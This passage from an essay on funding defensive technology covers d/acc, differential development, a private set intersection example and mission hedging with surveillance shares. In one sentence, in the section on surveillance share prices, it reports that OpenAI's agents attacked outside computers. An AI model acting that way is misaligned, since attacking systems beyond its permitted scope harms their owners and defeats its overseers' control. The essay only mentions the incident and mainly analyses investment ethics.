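| Cyber-defence | Encryption, secure hardware, proofs that reveal no underlying data | Safer communications for the secret police, and hidden payments |
| Information defence | Prediction markets, and notes in which users with opposing views correct false posts | Control over public debate, if the ruler chooses who may take part |

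In November 2024, Buterin spoke with Hanson and Eli Dourado at a d/acc summit. The programme for their *d/acc closing panel* (2024) also lists neurotechnology and longevity, which overlap with technologies that worry Caplan, such as brain scans and life extension. Investors therefore need to know more about a product than that it is called "defensive".

In *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin (January 2025) added "democratic" to the description of d/acc. He also discussed how to pay for public goods, products that benefit people whether or not they have paid for them.

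Most of Buterin's known support for defensive technology has come as gifts, not investments. Balvi, a fund he set up during the Covid pandemic, had about $100 million for work such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air. In November 2025 he gave 128 ether, then worth almost $400,000, to each of two private messaging projects, Session and SimpleX. In January 2026 he said he had set aside 16,384 ether, about $45 million, for open and secure software and hardware.

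Investors have also tried the idea. 80,000 Hours describes a programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. The programme paid participants' living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas for defensive companies, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

### Differential technology development and its tests for investors

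Buterin's approach is a version of differential technological development, a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a vaccine platform may save millions more lives if it is ready a year before a new pathogen appears than if it is ready a year after.

Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the principle for funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky product less dangerous, as a seat belt does for a car. Defensive technologies protect people from harm caused by someone else's technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal. An investor in surveillance could fund all three kinds, such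 as audit logs, tools that detect spyware, and a way to find criminals without building a database of everyone.

Bostrom also answers the excuse that someone else will build a technology anyway. He writes that a developer's work would be a waste of time if it made no difference to when an invention arrived. Even a one-month delay could matter if a dangerous technology adds risk every month until a defence exists. An investor therefore can't easily claim to speed up useful technology while having no effect on its harmful uses.

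Buterin does not offer a formal checklist, but his argument suggests some questions to ask a company:

- If a hostile government seized the company, what could it learn about users, or switch off?
- Does the product still protect someone whose government refuses to cooperate?
- Does it help defenders more than attackers?
- Can outsiders check the answers, for example by reading the software's code?
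- Would someone else have paid for it?

Palantir's software does badly on the first question because it is designed to make a government's records easier to search. Pegasus fails the third because it is designed to break into phones. An air filter easily passes the first four questions.

The last question often favours defensive technology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen observes that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. For instance, a filter in a school also protects the pupils' grandparents, but the manufacturer cannot charge them. Returns may therefore be low, but for the same reason other investors are less likely to provide the money. In the earlier formula, r is low and p is high. Nielsen says neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of making protection profitable. He suggests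 taxing companies for the dangers they create, which would require a law.

### How to compare two lists without revealing them

Nielsen also asks whether surveillance could protect liberty. He thinks existing systems could be much better, because they rarely have much outside oversight or divide the work among organisations with different motives. Cryptography may be part of the answer.

Suppose the police have a list of wanted people and an airline has a list of passengers. The police want to know whether anyone is on both lists but don't want to reveal whom they are looking for, and the airline doesn't want to hand over every passenger's name. A technique called private set intersection lets them find the matches without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

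1. Both sides use the same public rule to turn names into numbers. In this tiny example, Ben becomes 3, Cara 6 and Dov 4. Ben and Cara are passengers, while Cara and Dov are on the police list.
2. Each side chooses a secret number. The airline chooses 3 and the police choose 5.
3. The airline raises its passengers' numbers to the power of 3, divides by 47 and keeps only the remainders. Ben becomes 27 and Cara 28. It sends 27 and 28 to the police.
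4. The police raise these to the power of 5 and again keep the remainders after dividing by 47. They get 42 and 2, and return them in the same order.
5. The police do the same to their own list. Cara becomes 21 and Dov 37. They send these numbers to the airline.
6. The airline raises them to the power of 3 and gets 2 and 34.
7. The number 2 now appears in both results. It is the second number the police returned, so the airline knows that Cara is the match.

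The method works because the order of the two secret steps doesn't matter. Raising 6 to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same remainder as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. The airline learns that the police list has one other name but not that it is Dov's, and the police never learn that Ben is flying. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers too large for any existing computer to do this in a reasonable time.

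SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, uses a related method to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer is making or revealing the list, which could help someone make a bioweapon. This gives some of the protection Bostrom wants from monitored suppliers, with much less surveillance of ordinary scientists.

The technique can also provide part of his structured transparency. The police could split their secret step with a court, so that neither can run a search alone. A judge could then require a warrant for every name before performing the court's half.

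But the method works whoever is on the list. In 1942 the German occupiers could have used it to compare a list of Jews with a list of train passengers. It would have protected the privacy of every passenger except those they meant to kill. A dishonest police force could also put the whole country on its list and learn the name of every passenger the airline reported as a match. A court that holds half the secret can prevent this only while it is independent.

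### How defensive tools can serve repression and crime

The Covid pandemic showed how much the design of a protective tool matters. China gave people health codes on their phones, and a red code could stop someone from travelling. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 bank customers, many of whom wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The system let the officials stop a protest without arresting anyone, although the authorities later punished five of them.

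Singapore told residents that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. Apple and Google offered a different design, in which phones exchanged random codes with others nearby. People who tested positive could publish the codes their phones had sent, and every other phone checked for a match on its own. There was no central list of meetings for the police to demand, but health officials also learned less about how the virus was spreading, which was a real drawback in a pandemic.

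Encryption and other privacy tools have the opposite problem, because they protect criminals along with everyone else. Tornado Cash is a program that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace payments. Buterin said he had used it to give money to Ukraine after Russia invaded, without exposing the recipients. But it also helped to finance North Korea's government, which comes closest to totalitarianism today. The US Treasury said that North Korean state hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million.

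In 2023 Buterin and several co-authors proposed a partial remedy called Privacy Pools. Users can prove that their money did not come from a list of known thefts, without revealing which deposit was theirs. This would make stolen money harder to spend, but someone has to write the list, and a government could demand that it include dissidents' donations. The proposal lets different groups keep different lists, which protects dissidents only as long as shops and exchanges are free to choose among them.

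Physical defences that let every country easily defend itself would protect tyrannies as well as democracies. Allied armies ended Nazi rule by invading Germany, and such defences would make an invasion like that harder. But they would also make it harder to impose a world government by force. Someone who shares Caplan's fear of a single world state should probably accept that tradeoff, though it could leave people in countries like North Korea under repression for longer.

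Encryption also offers little protection under a government as intrusive as the one in Bostrom's thought experiment. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break any codes, because the tags could show them what people typed and read. Defensive technology can make such a system harder to introduce, but it can't do much for people already required to wear the tags.

Bostrom's strongest reply to Buterin is that some attacks may have no affordable defence. Air filters and vaccines might stop an engineered virus, but nothing protects a city from a nuclear bomb in a neighbour's kitchen. Differential development can delay such a threat, but Bostrom doubts it can solve the problem alone.

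Buterin seems to accept a version of this point for AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) summarises his two proposals. The first would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. The second is a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week.

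He usually distrusts central power of this kind, but he limits it here. Each approval would apply to every chip in the world, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while shutting down another's. A tyrant who captured the system could halt advanced AI everywhere, including at home, but could not use it to watch anyone.

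## Holding surveillance shares to pay for opposing surveillance

Most of Buterin's support for defensive technology has come as gifts. One proposal for funding such gifts is mission hedging, in which an investor holds assets that gain value when the problem they want to fight gets worse, so that they have more money to fight it. For example, a charity that opposes surveillance might buy shares in surveillance companies. If surveillance spread, the charity's profits on the shares would pay for more lawyers, campaigns and privacy tools.

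The term comes from *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), a working paper by Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve. Foundations usually either sell shares in companies they object to or ignore what the companies do and seek the best return. Roth Tran argues that both approaches overlook the timing of a foundation's needs. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, needs more money when smoking increases, which is also when tobacco companies tend to do well.

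### How the model works

Roth Tran imagines a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity such as smoking. It chooses its investments, and an outside event changes both the amount of smoking and the value of its shares. The foundation then spends everything it has on reducing smoking.

The result depends on whether an extra dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran gives two reasons it might. If an advertising campaign persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, it helps more people when there are more smokers. Each additional bit of damage can also do more harm than the last, as when a species loses the last piece of its habitat.

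In simplified form, the expected good from each dollar invested is:

**E(v × R) = E(v) × E(R) + Cov(v, R)**

R is what the invested dollar becomes, and v is the good a dollar does when the foundation spends it. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Cov, the covariance, is positive if v and R tend to be high in the same futures. A foundation that seeks only high returns ignores the covariance.

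*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) gives a climate example. A foundation with $1 million can earn $50,000 from a diversified portfolio. Fossil-fuel shares would earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Each $1,000 spent on the climate buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. The fossil-fuel shares earn less on average, $35,000, but they buy an expected 3,050 years of healthy life, compared with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio.

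Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against divestment in general. A pension fund such as ABP invests to pay pensions, not to fight surveillance, so it would have little use for the strategy.

### A surveillance example

This example extends the work to surveillance shares, using invented numbers. Suppose the threat of tyranny has a 0.2 probability of growing. A surveillance share triples in value if the threat grows and halves if it doesn't, while a neutral asset keeps its value either way. A dollar spent on opposition does five units of good if the threat grows and one if it doesn't.

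| | Good done if the threat grows (probability 0.2) | Good done if it does not (probability 0.8) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance share | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Neutral asset | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.8 |
| Surveillance share, if the regime blocks the money | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Neutral asset, if the regime blocks the money | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 |

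If opponents can still spend their money, the share does almost twice as much good as the neutral asset. It earns no more on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1), so the whole advantage comes from having more money when it is most useful.

### Why lock-in reverses the result

In the last two rows of the table, the regime seizes or blocks its opponents' money. The surveillance share still triples, but its owner can't use the gain and has less to spend in the future where opposition is still possible. In this case, the neutral asset does twice as much good as the share.

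Hillebrandt notices a similar limit in the climate case. As warming gets worse, a dollar may do more good for a while, then less once it is too late to act. With tyranny, that point may come more abruptly, because a totalitarian government would be very unlikely to let a rich foundation pay for opposition.

If one country became a tyranny, a foundation in another might keep its money and go on helping dissidents. The world government that Caplan and Thiel fear would leave nowhere safe to keep the money, so mission hedging makes more sense against tyranny in a single country.

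Lock-in can matter even if it is not certain. If the share triples whether or not lock-in follows, as in the example, it remains the better choice as long as a growing threat has less than an 80% chance of ending in lock-in. Suppose instead that half of growing threats end in lock-in, and that the share rises fivefold in those cases, because the regime buys so much surveillance, but only keeps its value in the others. It still triples on average when the threat grows, but it now does 0.9 units of good, against 1.3 for the neutral asset, because most of its gains come when nobody can use them.

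A donor who expects lock-in also has a reason to spend early. If funding opposition does any good today, spending the money now is better than holding either asset until the regime blocks the money. The donor could instead wait and sell the shares when the threat starts to grow, but would have to notice that growth before the regime acted.

### Whether surveillance shares rise with the threat

If a civil-liberties foundation had bought Storebrand's $24 million stake in Palantir in October 2024, the stake would have been worth over $72 million by June 2026. By then, Palantir was helping ICE with deportations. But investors were also excited about AI, and Palantir sells to companies as well as governments, so its share price could rise because banks like the software, or fall while government surveillance grows.

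Other surveillance companies were poor investments. SenseTime's shares slumped within months of its listing, and Oregon's pension fund probably lost the money it had put into NSO. Evidence of abuse can bring sanctions and lawsuits, which push the share price down just when opponents of surveillance most need money.

AI shares are not a reliable substitute. *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) notes that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers that same month, so the shares fell as the danger was becoming more obvious. One month is weak evidence about the long run, but a donor may have to pay for a campaign when shares are down.

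Hillebrandt recommends investing in companies that cause the harm over companies that only tend to do well when it grows. He adds that companies can weaken the hedge by protecting themselves, as when the meat producer Tyson invested in plant-based burgers. He also suggests buying life insurance for dissidents who receive death threats and pledging the payout to efforts against the regime. If an insurer would sell such a policy, the payout would track repression much more closely than a share price does.

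Putting a lot of money into one industry is also costly. An investment that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends at 75% of its starting value, so large price swings reduce long-run growth. In the online discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, the researcher Michael Dickens estimated that a portfolio of AI shares with twice the market's volatility would grow by about 1.6% a year when the whole market grew by 5%. Using one set of assumptions, which he called fairly arbitrary, he found that a donor worried about AI should put 8.2% of their money into AI shares and the rest into the global market. A hedger who accepted similar assumptions about surveillance would put only a modest share of their money into that industry.

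### How the investor gets the shares and spends the gains

The holding must not help the company. Buying listed shares such as Palantir's usually has only a tiny effect on the company. Hillebrandt warns that seed money is different, because a harmful start-up might not exist without it. Thiel's early investment in Palantir and the foreign funding rounds for SenseTime would fail this condition unless other investors would have supplied the money. Roth Tran suggests that a worried foundation could use stock options, which gain value with the share price without making the foundation a shareholder.

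Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, follows a version of mission hedging. He invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety, reasoning that the world needs his donations more if AI advances faster. He argues that founders like Anthropic's could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Even if so, having a backer known for supporting safety research may have helped the company recruit.

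The investor also has to spend the gains on opposition. In the surveillance example, a hedger who spends less than about 53% of the final sum on opposing surveillance does less good than someone who holds the neutral asset and spends all of it. Even an investor willing to do this may be unable to sell in time. Tallinn has acknowledged that shares in private companies are hard to sell, which makes his policy less useful if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

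Thiel could defend his current Palantir shares as a mission hedge if he committed the gains to fighting state surveillance, but that would not justify his early investment.

### The objection from complicity

A mission hedger chooses a company because it profits from harm, so they can't say they hardly knew what it did, as Norway's wealth fund could at first say about Cognyte. But a hedger who buys a few listed shares contributes almost nothing to the company's work and hopes the company will fail. They would bear very little blame under Lepora and Goodin's formula, but more under Kutz's account, which emphasizes deliberate participation.

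Roth Tran discusses the philosopher William Irvine's 1987 essay on the ethics of investing. Irvine rejected the principle that it is always wrong to benefit from others' wrongdoing. He took more seriously the principle that it is wrong to enable wrongdoing, and considered a version with an exception for cases where refusing would have even worse consequences. He did not accept that a purchase is harmless just because it is small, because he thought investors should also ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

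Roth Tran thinks mission hedging can pass that test. Even together, the foundations fighting a particular harm probably own too few shares to help the companies that cause it, and they could agree to keep their combined holdings small. This is a good answer to the charge of enabling abuse, provided the foundations spend the money well. But Susan Francois, the sister behind the Palantir proposal, objects to the profits themselves, and this argument does not address that objection.

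The objection is also practical, because a Uyghur group might refuse to work with a charity that owned Hikvision shares, however carefully the charity explained its reasons. Roth Tran found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most would not need to worry about offending donors. A campaign group usually depends on both donations and the trust of the people it defends, so owning the shares would be riskier for it.

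### How self-interest distorts an investor's judgement

Suppose a civil-liberties group holds $30 million of its $100 million endowment in surveillance shares and is considering a campaign for a law that would cut their value by 40%. Winning would cost the group $12 million, more than two years' spending if its annual budget is $5 million. In theory it should welcome the loss, because the law would also reduce the need for its work. But Roth Tran warns that employees whose salaries depend on such an endowment might fight the companies less hard. Even honest employees might come to think that another campaign was more realistic.

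The same problem has come up in AI safety. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) wrote that about half of his stock investments were in AI companies. In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that donors who own such shares have an incentive to believe that dangerous AI is far off and that a pause is impossible. Someone replied that donors could keep the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. This removes most of the personal gain but not the whole conflict. As the critic pointed out, a donor may still want to be the person who gives away a billion dollars, and a pause could prevent that.

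Todd shared the worry about bias but thought divestment could be very expensive. He estimated that if AI transformed the economy, donors without AI shares might miss more than 90% of their potential returns. The critic replied that the largest gains might come only months before a catastrophe, too late to spend them. This is the lock-in problem again. A donor with a large unrealised profit is also badly placed to judge how much time is left.

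Self-interest can bias any investor in surveillance, not just a mission hedger, because anyone who uses the earlier risk formula has to guess its numbers. Suppose an unbiased estimate would put h (harm) at 3 and p (protection) at 2, so the investment raises the risk. An investor who underestimates the harm by a fifth and overestimates the protection by a quarter gets 2.4 and 2.5, and concludes that the investment lowers the risk. Neither error is large, and the investor may sincerely believe both estimates.

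An investor's bias is a reason to let people without shares make the estimates, and to set limits before much money is at stake. It is not evidence that a company does harm, and critics have biases too. A mission hedger could write down when to sell and how to spend the proceeds, and give an independent trustee the power to enforce those rules. The people planning campaigns don't need to know which shares the group owns. These safeguards will sometimes force a sale just before the price rises, and an investor who resents that may already care more about the shares than the cause.
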